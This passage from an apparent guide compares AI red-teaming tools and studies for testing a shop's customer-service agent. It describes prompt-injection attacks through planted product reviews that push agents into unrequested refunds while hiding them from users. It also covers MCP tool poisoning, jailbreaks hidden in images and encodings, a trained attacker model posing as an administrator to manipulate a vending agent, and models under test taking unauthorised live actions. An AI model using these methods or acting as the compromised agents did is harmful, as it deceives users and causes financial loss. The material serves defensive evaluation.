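| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |

Some of the changes in the last column would be of little use to a criminal, such as a payment scheduled one day late. The harmful changes are closer to what an attacker would want. For an unrelated goal, AgentDojo's code checks for the finished result, but for most of the changed tasks it only checks for a matching tool call. The shop should still test for a refund of the wrong amount as well as for a refund that nobody requested.

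The customer's wording also affects the risk. *AutoDojo* groups user tasks by how much they leave the agent to decide. In its banking tests, adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended tasks and 13.9% of the time on fully specified ones. The groups are small, but "sort out my order" is probably a riskier request than "refund order 1044".

The security company Gray Swan tested agents on a much larger scale in a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some of the planted text was in fields such as product reviews. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it, much like the reply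 about the kettle.

Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these rates include unsubmitted practice attempts. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The number of successes grew steadily with the number of attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

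Under the rules, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, unlike a stranger posting a review. But they couldn't continue an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation of PyRIT

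These environments measure models, but a team also needs to know whether its red-teaming tool can test an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, examined this for PyRIT in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), which covers several kinds of attack. One gives the agent a temporary administrator role and checks whether it keeps using the extra powers afterwards. Another tells the agent it already has a permission that it was never given. Others push it to misuse a tool or gradually change its goal.

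PyRIT did well at sending attacks in bulk, adapting them over a conversation, scoring the replies and keeping a full log. Its main weakness was that it evaluated only the replies.

| What the tester wants to know | The Alliance's verdict on PyRIT |
|---|---|
| Does the agent give in to gradual pressure? | Supported |
| Does it accept a false memory? | Supported, but judged only from its replies |
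| Does it misuse a tool? | Partly supported, because PyRIT sees what the agent writes but not the tool call |
| Does its behaviour drift over a long task? | Partly supported, with no built-in way to detect drift |
| Have its memory or permissions changed? | Not supported |
| Do several agents fail together? | Not supported |

The evaluation rates PyRIT's support for testing an agent's responses at 80% and for testing the whole system at 40%. It gives no method for calculating these figures, so they are best read as opinions.

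It also contains results for two sets of 20 prompts. The model refused 18 of the false-memory prompts and complied with one. It refused 19 of the tool-misuse prompts and complied with none. But these numbers appear in a test plan, under a heading about the expected output format, and may only be examples. Even if they are real, zero successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The sample scripts also connect PyRIT to a chat model without tools, so a request to transfer money could only produce text.

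PyRIT 1.0 came out a month later with more ready-made scenarios, so the complaint that it lacks them is partly out of date. A tester can fill the main gap with a custom scorer that connects PyRIT to the payment records. The Cloud Security Alliance counts such connections as extra engineering work.

### Testing Model Context Protocol connections

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools. *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for agents. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use.

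Tool descriptions give an attacker another place to hide instructions, an attack called tool poisoning. Suppose a shop connects its assistant to a courier's MCP server to track parcels. If the tracking tool's description contains an instruction to include the customer's full order history with every request, the assistant may do so, and the customer will see only a delivery date. In a "rug pull", the server becomes malicious only after the shop has approved it.

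Promptfoo's *MCP Security Testing Guide* has three set-ups for different parts of the problem:

- Promptfoo can attack through the assistant, as a customer would, to see whether a chat message can misuse the tools.
- It can connect the assistant to the shop's real server and a rogue one at the same time. Promptfoo supplies a rogue server whose tool description asks for copies of customers' data.
- It can call the shop's server directly, with no model involved. This shows whether the refund tool itself checks who is asking and rejects bad inputs.

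The third set-up is ordinary software testing, but it may be the most valuable for the shop. If the refund tool rejects any order more than 30 days old, a prompt injection can't bypass that limit by manipulating the model.

Promptfoo's *MCP Plugin* adds eight kinds of attack, including attempts to find hidden functions, slip extra values into a tool call or trigger endless calls. It writes attack messages and analyses the model's responses, so the developer needs to include the record of tool calls in what it grades. One of Promptfoo's example agents comes closer to testing actions, because the agent fails if it calls a rogue server's tool.

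garak's description on PyPI, the Python package index, names no probe specifically for MCP. The nearest is agent_breaker, which attacks whatever tools the agent has. Rubinlake notes that abuse of business rules, such as a return limit, needs other tests.

DeepTeam can test an MCP connection from the client side if the function that links DeepTeam to the application runs an agent with MCP tools and returns the tool calls along with the reply. To test for tool poisoning, the developer would probably have to build a rogue MCP server.

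### AI-Infra-Guard: from the server to the model

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard covers more of the system than any of these tools. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into four layers and uses a different method for each.

| Layer | What the tool looks for | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | AI software with known security holes | 107 rules identify 75 programs, and 1,443 rules match them to known flaws |
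| Tools | Dangerous MCP servers and agent skills | A language model reads the code or, for MCP, calls a live server's tools |
| Agent | Leaks, tool abuse, indirect injection and access to other people's records | A language model attacks the agent in conversation |
| Model | Jailbreaks | More than 26 attack methods and about 7,250 prompts from 16 collections |

An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that adds an ability to an agent. AI-Infra-Guard compares a skill's stated function with what its files would do, without running the skill.

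The agent scan first identifies the agent's abilities. It then starts with plain requests, moves to stronger attacks only after a refusal, and stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one case. This saves money, but it produces a list of flaws rather than a success rate. One especially reliable check tries to make the agent fetch a web page that contains a secret marker, and counts a success only if the marker appears in the reply.

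Its test for indirect injection is weaker. It puts an imitation document inside a single chat message, which is the workaround from the kettle example. This wouldn't show whether the shop's search retrieves a planted review or whether a refund follows.

The main experiment covers only the skill scanner. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,520 cases and ran the scanner with nine models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it caught 99.7% of the bad skills and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it caught 96.4% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. With GPT 5.5, it wrongly flagged 18.7% of the harmless skills.

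All nine sets of figures fit a sample of 390 bad skills and 166 harmless ones, so the published scores probably come from about a tenth of the benchmark. Bad skills make up 70% of that sample. If they made up only 1% of a marketplace, only about 13% of the skills the scanner flagged would be bad, at the Claude error rates.

For the infrastructure layer, the paper gives the number of rules but not how often they are right. Some false alarms are likely, because 87 of the rules report a flaw whenever they recognise a program, whatever its version. The chapter on the agent scan gives no detection rates either. AI-Infra-Guard's coverage is promising, but there is little evidence yet of how well most of it works. Its web interface has no login, according to a warning from the project cited by Agent Security Index, so anyone who tries the tool should keep that interface off the public internet.

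### What a simulated agent can show about a real one

A successful attack in a simulation is good evidence of a weakness in the model. The attacks that CAISI's team wrote for the simulated office also worked in the simulated bank, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack worked across many scenarios and models. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to beat the weaker ones, but not the reverse. If the shop's model fails in AgentDojo, it will probably fail on a planted review too, unless something else in the application stops the attack.

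A low success rate is much weaker evidence about the real assistant. Besides the jump from 11% to 81%, there is evidence that the tests are too easy. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a study that used a simple filter to cut the success rate to zero on four public agent benchmarks and concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening.

The simulation also leaves out the shop's own code, which can make the real risk lower or higher. The refund function may reject old orders, or the document search may return another customer's address without any attack. A real refund may send an email and change the stock records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an environment imitated by a language model can't reproduce every outside effect. It recommends that security claims state the agent's permissions, the versions of the model and surrounding software, and both task performance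 and attack results.

Some tests are moving closer to real products. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bug bounty for indirect injections against agent software already in use.

The shop can run its most realistic test on a full copy of its application, filled with invented customers and connected to a payment account that moves no money. The developer can plant a malicious review, ask the assistant about the kettle, and then check the search results, the refund request and the payment record in turn. Repeating the question with a harmless review shows whether the assistant still does its job.

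The test copy must be properly cut off from live systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites an Anthropic report in which models under test took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In some cases the test environment was misconfigured, and in others it had internet access by design.

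## Reports from people who use the tools

Professional testers run into problems that experiments leave out, such as a login that expires halfway through a scan. But their reports have no control group, so when a team finds flaws with PyRIT, nobody knows how many of them it would have found by hand.

Several of the people reporting also make or sell the tools. Microsoft maintains PyRIT, and Microsoft (2025) announced new features for the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, a commercial product with PyRIT built in. Dreadnode sells a red-teaming platform, and according to Agent Security Index, the security company CrowdStrike has announced a deal for it. People with a stake in the tools are probably most believable when they describe what their tools can't do.

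### Microsoft's 100 products

The operators in Microsoft's red team used PyRIT for the repetitive work of producing and converting prompts, running multi-turn attacks and scoring large numbers of replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that this helped the team find serious flaws faster and cover more kinds of risk. They don't say how many flaws the team found with PyRIT and how many by hand.

People still decided which harms to look for, and often whether one had occurred. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider language models fairly good at recognising hate speech but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team needed experts. Testing in another language required someone who also knew the culture. In one operation, the team examined how a chatbot responded to users in emotional distress, which requires a person to judge how a reply would feel to the user.

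Some of the successful attacks were simple. One model refused harmful requests typed as text but complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture. In another case, a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and the testers reached internal systems with a malicious file. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often simple attacks are enough.

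The video case is still a useful warning for the shop, because its customers upload photographs of damaged goods. The assistant could pass every test in garak or Promptfoo while the program that reads the photographs has a well-known vulnerability. An ordinary scanner for outdated software would be more likely to find that vulnerability.

After another 12 months of attacking agents already in use, the team added seven categories to its list of the ways agents fail (Microsoft, 2026). Someone usually has to recognise a new kind of failure before a tool can test for it.

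### Connecting a tool to a client's application

Geoff Walton tests clients' applications at the security consultancy TrustedSec. In *LLMHaxor Update*, Walton (2026) recalls that a year earlier he had to write adapters before he could use PyRIT or a similar framework on a client's application. By September 2026 this was easier. With garak, a tester often only has to adjust the format of one request, and a language model can write an adapter if necessary.

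As in ordinary website testing, the tester still has to keep a session open, get access tokens (temporary passes that show a user has logged in) and notice when the tokens expire.

Suppose the shop's tokens last 30 minutes and a scan takes two hours. For the last hour and a half, every attack gets an error message instead of a reply from the assistant, so the results from three quarters of the scan are worthless. A judge that checks for refunds would record that the assistant resisted. If the error message contains no refusal phrases, as may happen, a judge that checks for those would record hundreds of successful attacks.

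Walton also warns that testers who format messages incorrectly may not be testing the layer they intend to test. The shop's web server might reject a badly formed attack before the assistant sees it, which would look like good security. Or the developer might connect the tool directly to the model and skip the shop's filters. A simple precaution is to include an ordinary question with a known answer, such as the length of the return window, and to check the assistant's own logs for the attacks.

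Some clients insist that testers work on a machine the client supplies, which may have no internet access. Most tools need a lot of other software, and many need a model hosted elsewhere. Walton's own free tool, LLMHaxor, runs small models locally and installs without special permissions. It works inside Burp Suite, a widely used program for testing websites.

Walton is promoting the tool, but he admits that until this update it couldn't test chats that run over WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that replies can stream in. Many chat services now use WebSockets, so it makes sense for a developer to check how the shop's chat sends its messages before choosing any tool. Walton doesn't report how many flaws he found with LLMHaxor or anything else, so his account is evidence only about set-up.

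### An agent that picks and runs the attacks

Dreadnode's system is meant to remove most of this set-up work. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses the attack methods, writes the script, runs it and sorts the results by severity. In the test on Llama Scout, Dheekonda and colleagues gave the agent 68 goals that involved harmful or biased content. The agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 tries, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

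The reported success rate of 85% is hard to square with the paper's own breakdown:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial success | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% matches the 573 "findings" that the platform recorded. But the model complied fully or partially with only 421 attacks, so the other 152 findings seem to be attacks that it refused. The platform rated exactly 152 findings as low severity, which supports this reading. About 60% is therefore a better estimate of how often the attacks fully worked. Even that figure depends on a single model, Moonshot AI's Kimi, which served as both attacker and judge.

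No team did the same job by hand to check the reduction "from weeks to hours" claimed in the paper's title. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the test used a limited selection of attacks (three of the system's more than 45 methods) and that a full assessment would take days. The three hours also can't include a careful check of the results, because a person reading the 573 findings at two minutes each would need about 19 hours.

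Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is little evidence about the strongest current models. Dheekonda told the outlet that the agent running the tests sometimes refuses to build a legitimate attack because its underlying model treats the request as harmful. The study used Kimi for that reason.

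### Manual and automated attacks on the same challenges

Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 messages that 1,674 users sent to 30 of Crucible's language-model challenges. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a chatbot to reveal a secret. The table counts each user once for each challenge they tried. The number for the manual group is calculated from the paper's other figures.

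| How the user attacked | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With both | 187 | 63.1% |

Taken together, the users who automated at least some of their attacks solved 69.5%.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison with real users, but the users chose their own methods. People who can write a script are probably more skilled, and they were certainly more persistent, averaging about 473 messages per automated session compared with eight per manual session. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from the logs who used automation. Their first rule was to label any session with ten or fewer messages as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three tries lowers the manual success rate.

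The choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users, with their actual success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as before. Automated users had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those comparisons include only a few automated users. The study also counts any script as automation, so it can't show whether PyRIT or garak would give the same advantage.

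Mulla and colleagues recommend combining manual and automated attacks, with people finding promising ideas and software trying variations. In their data, however, users who mixed the two solved fewer challenges than those who only used automation. The mixed group may have faced harder challenges, since many people probably write a script only after failing by hand.

People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation. This is partly because few people would bother to automate a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. In one of the paper's examples, an automated session needed 614 tries to get a protected table out of a database. The message that worked misspelled the table's name, and the chatbot refused the request but printed the contents anyway. On another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth try by presenting it as the answer to a riddle.

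### Do the tools replace expert testers?

In June 2025, Dreadnode's *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could solve challenges on Crucible without human help. Each model got 70 challenges and, in most cases, ten runs at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges (61%) at least once and succeeding in 47% of its runs. It was much better at prompt injection than at breaking into the surrounding software.

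In *AIRTBench*, Dawson and colleagues report that models took minutes where people took hours or days. But Mulla and colleagues timed Crucible's users from their first message to the solution, including any breaks. If the human times in *AIRTBench* were measured the same way, they partly reflect time spent away from the task, such as sleep.

The strongest evidence for automation comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI recreated the indirect-injection scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

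*The Attacker Moves Second* gives the best evidence on the other side. It compares a prize competition with more than 500 participants to an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The two studies count human successes very differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* treats all participants as one team, so a single success by anyone counts, while the search got only one run per scenario. The best individual succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the only two others who tried all 29 did worse than the search. For most combinations of model and defence in the paper's results, fewer than 10% of submissions worked.

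OpenAI's comparison seems to do the reverse. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the human result as an average success rate, so it probably reflects typical attacks rather than the best that the competitors managed together. GPT-Red could test attacks on the target and revise them based on the results before submitting one. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without this access, and much better with it. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from practice against the target, but its training clearly helped too, because it also beat GPT-5.5 when both had this access.

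Automation can already beat a typical tester, though in 2025 a large group of people could still beat one automated search. Neither study compares GPT-Red with a skilled team given equal time and access to the target, a comparison a company would need before replacing its testers.

The people who build these systems don't recommend replacing human testers with them. Wallace and colleagues say their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may find kinds of attack it never tried. OpenAI still uses human testers alongside it. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people remain better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of target. He hadn't formally compared the two, but he had little commercial reason to say this.

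Other arguments for keeping people involved rest on interviews and reasoning instead of test results. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers, one participant says that human experts have to supply the first examples and principles in any field where an automated tool has no data. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) concludes that automation should support human judgement because red teaming has no standard definition of success. These are good reasons to involve people in setting up a test and judging its results, but weaker reasons to have them write every attack.

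GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine shows how the work might be divided. An AI agent ran the machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers, much like the shop's assistant. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulated copy to practise on and three goals: cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine by using false information to make its message appear to come from an administrator.

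GPT-Red found the attack, but people had already decided what would count as harm and built a safe test environment. None of these studies tests whether software can do those two tasks as well as an expert. The shop can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal.

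## Criteria for choosing a tool

Before comparing tools, a team should decide which failures it most needs to find. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help them test the building, but can expose testers who are trying to talk their way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test may miss real weaknesses and leave the bank falsely confident. A shop that worries about improper refunds but runs only general jailbreaks would make the same mistake.

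### Ten questions to ask

| Criterion | Question | How the tools differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Can the tool attack the whole application and check what the application did? | CyberSecEval mainly tests models. The others can connect to a live application, but the developer usually has to supply the record of tool calls. |
| Failures covered | Does it test for the failures that would cost the most? | garak covers many general failures, CyberSecEval focuses on code and cyberattacks, and FuzzyAI on jailbreaks. Promptfoo, PyRIT, Giskard and DeepTeam can test a team's own rules. |
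| Source of attacks | Does the team need the same attacks every time, or new ones for its application? | garak, CyberSecEval and promptmap2 mainly send prepared attacks. PyRIT, Promptfoo, Giskard and DeepTeam mainly use an attacker model. FuzzyAI mixes fixed attacks with some fuzzing. |
| Judge | Can the team read, replace and measure the judge? | PyRIT can compare its judge with human labels. Giskard accepts checks written in ordinary code. promptmap2 keeps its pass and fail conditions in short files. |
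| Repeatability | Can developers run the same tests after every change? | Prepared attacks repeat easily. Promptfoo saves the attacks it generates and has a ready-made add-on for automatic runs. |
| Skill | Who will run it? | promptmap2 needs a system prompt and one command, and Promptfoo needs a configuration file. PyRIT takes the most expertise. |
| Test data | Which companies receive the description, the attacks and the replies? | Promptfoo uses its own servers by default. Most of the others send text only to the models that the developer chooses. |
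| Licence | Can the team build the tool into a product it sells? | Most of the licences allow this freely, but promptmap2's adds conditions. |
| Upkeep | Is anyone still changing the code? | FuzzyAI and promptmap2 have changed little or not at all in 2026. |
| Ownership | What else does the owner sell? | Some owners develop language models, and others sell testing platforms. |

Reach, failures covered and test data can each rule out a tool. For example, a tool that can't check whether the shop paid a refund is unsuitable even if its licence is convenient. The other criteria mostly help a team choose between the remaining tools.

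Agent Security Index recommends a shorter list of five checks: whether the tool attacks the real application, covers indirect injection, covers multi-turn conversations, runs automatically on every release, and reports results against a risk list that auditors know, such as OWASP's. The last check matters to companies that have to report to auditors. The list leaves out the judge, which can make all the other results wrong.

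Brokman and colleagues propose a stricter rule for regulators. If a scanner's judge falls below a set accuracy for a type of failure, the scanner shouldn't count as able to detect that failure, even if it has attacks for it. A team can use this rule without waiting for regulators. The shop could treat "disclosure of customer data" as untested until someone has checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on it.

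Repeatability matters most for continuous integration (CI), the automatic checks that run whenever developers change a program. Letting a failed check stop a release works well when the same input always gives the same result. Suppose a test suite has 200 tests, each with an independent 1% chance of failing because of a false alarm or a rare model error. All 200 would pass only about 13% of the time (0.99^200), so a rule that every test must pass would stop about seven in eight releases, even if the application had not got worse.

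It is better to replay a small set of previously successful attacks after every change and stop the release if one of them triggers a payment. The full scan can run weekly, and a person can read the results.

A team that wants to keep its test data in-house has to check where the attacker and judge models run, as well as where the tool runs. Confident AI says that DeepTeam "runs locally", but the standard set-up requires an OpenAI key, so OpenAI receives the text that its model writes or judges. According to Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems*, the tool's usage statistics contain no prompts or outputs, and developers can turn them off. But Giskard's judge uses GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, unless the developer chooses another.

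### From ready-to-use to do-it-yourself

Brokman and colleagues place their four scanners on a scale from "ready-to-use" to "do-it-yourself". They recommend ready-to-use tools for red teams in large companies, which may have to test applications for hiring, sales and data analysis in the same month. They expect a firm with a single product to prefer a tool it can adapt. They give no exact positions, so garak and Giskard's places in this table are inferred from their descriptions.

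| Tool | Place on the scale | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | Ready-to-use | Teams testing models that write software |
| garak | Nearer ready-to-use | Red teams that cover many kinds of application |
| Giskard | In the middle | Teams that want tailored tests with little manual work |
| PyRIT | Do-it-yourself | Red teams that write their own tests |

The scale combines how far a team can adapt a tool with how much work that takes, and the two are better judged separately. In 2024, PyRIT required users to write instructions for attacker and judge models, and a firm with one product may have nobody who can do that. Giskard could already tailor its attacks from a plain description of the application. Promptfoo, which the study left out, does the same, so both are better choices than PyRIT for many small firms.

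Some tools have also changed position on the scale since 2024. PyRIT now has ready-made scenarios, and garak has a probe that generates attacks for an agent's tools. Giskard has moved its automatic scan into version 3, so new users can now get both the scan and the newer scenarios in one version.

### OWASP's advice to buyers

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026, separates simple systems, such as chatbots that search documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that call tools. It is meant to help buyers recognise superficial tests that consist only of jailbreaks.

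Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes how OWASP tells buyers to judge vendors. Good vendors can reproduce their multi-turn tests, write custom tests that find something new, and have a person confirm the most serious findings. Their reports explain what a failure would mean for the business. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests of an agent that examine only its text.

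OWASP also warns against scores that nobody outside the vendor can explain or reproduce. For agents, it suggests measures such as the rate of unsafe tool calls. The shop could measure the share of attacks that led to a refund request and, separately, the share that led to a payment.

OWASP wrote its guidance for buyers, but most of it also applies to free tools. NVIDIA publishes the method behind garak's overall grade, so the grade isn't opaque. When PyRIT tests an agent, its standard scorers judge only the replies, which is one of OWASP's warning signs.

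Help Net Security's guidance also covers automatic runs in CI, safe test environments for tools that can do damage, and logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step. Buyers should find out how long the vendor keeps their data and whether an outside model provider receives it.

Within days, the German security company usd criticised the guidance for dividing systems too broadly into simple and advanced, because a seemingly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions (*OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”*, 2026). For example, a buyer might class the shop's assistant as simple because it answers customers' questions, although its refund tool makes it an agent.

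usd also objects that the guidance emphasises automated tools too much and neglects the website, databases and other software around the model. The company sells tests by human experts, so it has an interest in the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss, since flaws in that surrounding software can give an attacker a way in without any prompt injection. A separate OWASP guide partly answers it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists conventional security testing as one of three parts of testing an AI system, alongside performance checks and attacks on the model.

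### Licences, releases and upkeep

Agent Security Index took most of the details below from GitHub on 9 November 2026. The version numbers for garak, PyRIT and Giskard come from the projects' own package pages, which are more recent.

| Tool | Owner | Licence | Latest release | Last code change as of 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
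| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0, after 9 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1, after 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | 3.0.1, by November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| DeepTeam | Confident AI | Apache 2.0 | 1.0.9, 12 November 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| FuzzyAI | CyberArk | Apache 2.0 | None | 6 February 2026 |
| promptmap2 | Utku Şen | GPL-3.0 | None | 1 December 2025 |

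The index doesn't include CyberSecEval, whose fourth version came out in 2025.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let a company build a tool into a product without publishing the product's code. GPL-3.0 requires a company that distributes a program built from GPL code to offer the program's source code under the same licence. But anyone can run a GPL program privately, so the shop can test its assistant with promptmap2 without publishing anything. The licence matters more to a security company that wants to sell a scanner based on promptmap2.

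promptmap2 is licensed under GPL-3.0, as the project's own page, *promptmap*, states. The record of its code repository, SourceForge's *promptmap2* (2026) and Agent Security Index also list GPL-3.0. Promptfoo's 2025 comparison mistakenly lists the licence as MIT.

When the index checked FuzzyAI, its code hadn't changed for nine months, so all of its 2026 changes came in the first six weeks of the year. promptmap2 hadn't changed in 2026. Both can still be useful, because an old attack that still works is worth finding. But neither tool has had any attacks added since its last code change, and a change in a model provider's interface could stop either one from connecting.

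FuzzyAI and promptmap2 have no numbered releases. Two people who install FuzzyAI from its repository at different times may get different code without noticing. A team that uses either tool should record the commit hash, the string of letters and numbers that identifies the exact version of the code on GitHub.

DeepTeam's developers changed its code in October 2026, but its latest GitHub release was almost a year old by then. Someone who installs that release may therefore miss recent fixes.

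The date of a tool's last change is only a rough guide to how well the tool is maintained, since the change may just correct a spelling mistake. Frequent releases also have drawbacks. PyRIT 1.0 required existing users to convert their scripts, and garak's overall scores aren't comparable between versions. A team will learn more from a small trial against the model it uses than from the date, and it can then stay on the version it tested until it has a reason to switch.

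### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo. It planned to build the company's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and promised to keep building the open-source project (OpenAI, 2026). Webster and D'Angelo, who founded Promptfoo in 2024, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would keep supporting a range of providers and models. They also said that 130,000 developers were using it each month. By April the project's page described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

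So far OpenAI has kept its promise. Promptfoo is still MIT-licensed, and it had a new release in October and code changes in November. But neither announcement says how long the promise lasts or which features will stay free.

The licence gives users some protection, because anyone can copy the code and maintain a separate version if OpenAI loses interest. But several tests that matter to the shop, including the e-commerce plugins and indirect injection, currently depend on Promptfoo's servers, which the copy wouldn't include.

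John-Mathews and Combessie (2026), in *Best AI agent red teaming tools in 2026*, argue that a tool's objectivity is inevitably in doubt when a model provider owns it. They work at Giskard, which competes with Promptfoo, and they offer no evidence that Promptfoo has tested OpenAI's models less strictly since OpenAI bought it. But a company that sells models benefits if its own models look safe, and it could influence the results without faking any, for example by being slow to add attacks that work on its models.

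Disqualifying tools owned by model developers would also exclude PyRIT, garak and CyberSecEval, because Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta all develop language models. Giskard and Confident AI don't compete with model providers, but they sell testing platforms, which gives them a reason to keep some useful features out of their free tools. According to Confident AI, DeepTeam powers its paid platform, which adds scheduled runs, severity scores and audit logs. Giskard (2026) said it was linking its free tools more closely to its paid Hub.

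promptmap2 is one researcher's project. Şen explains in *Testing Prompt Injection Attacks with promptmap2* that a stranger extracted the system prompts of Şen's own writing service within an hour of its announcement. There is no obvious commercial conflict here, but the project may stop if Şen does.

How much a tool's independence matters depends on the test. If the shop's payment records show a refund that nobody should have received, it doesn't matter who owns the tool that caused it. Ownership matters more when a company uses Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's. The company can reduce the risk of bias by running the same saved attacks on every model and using a judge from a provider that isn't in the comparison. A developer of rival models may also not want to send a description of an unreleased product to OpenAI's servers.

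### Vendors' own comparisons

Promptfoo ranked itself first in its 2025 list of five tools, though it disclosed the connection and linked to its competitors' documentation. But the first quality of a good tool in the list is a pleasant experience for developers, which is also the first thing the list advertises about Promptfoo. The list doesn't report running the five tools on the same application.

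Other vendors also favor their own products. John-Mathews and Combessie rank Giskard first of nine. They count its European base as a strength and list the lack of "European data & AI sovereignty" as a limitation of at least five rivals. Confident AI's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools 2026* recommends the company's paid platform ahead of its own free tool, DeepTeam. At most one of these three companies can be right about which product is best, though each may be right for the customers it had in mind.

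Feature tables also contain errors and go out of date. Besides the wrong licence for promptmap2, Promptfoo's table lists its own licence as "MIT/Apache", while its project page lists only MIT. John-Mathews and Combessie date OpenAI's purchase to 2025, a year early, and write that garak doesn't support tool calling, although it now has a probe for attacking an agent's tools. A reader can correct mistakes like these in a few minutes, but can't tell from a tick for "multi-turn" or "prompt injection" whether the attacks work or whether the judge detects the ones that do.

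Counts have the same weakness. Promptfoo credited garak with around 100 attack vectors in 2025, John-Mathews and Combessie credited it with more than 120 vulnerability categories in June 2026, and NVIDIA lists more than 190 probes. Some of the increase reflects growth, but the three figures are also counts of different things. Counts are hard to compare between tools too, because a garak probe may contain many prompts, while a promptmap2 rule contains one and a Promptfoo plugin generates five by default.

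A long list can also contain many versions of one idea. DeepTeam's 22 single-turn attack methods include Base64, ROT13, leetspeak and a method that sends text one character at a time, all of which disguise the wording of a request. They might help a team test a word filter, but they add little to a test of whether a customer can talk the shop's assistant into a late refund. In Orq's experiment, DeepTeam did better with a shorter list.

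A trial is a better way to choose a tool than reading vendors' pages, though the pages are useful for finding out what vendors claim their tools do. The shop could plant three known faults, such as a missing check on the age of an order, in a test copy of its assistant and give each candidate tool the same description and the same number of messages. A tool that finds none of the three is a poor choice for this application, regardless of its listed features. With only three faults, though, a small difference between tools could easily be due to luck.

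### What a run costs

The number of model calls grows quickly because several settings multiply each other. Suppose the shop has 200 test cases, tries each in three variants and repeats each variant five times, the default in both garak and promptmap2:

200 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 conversations

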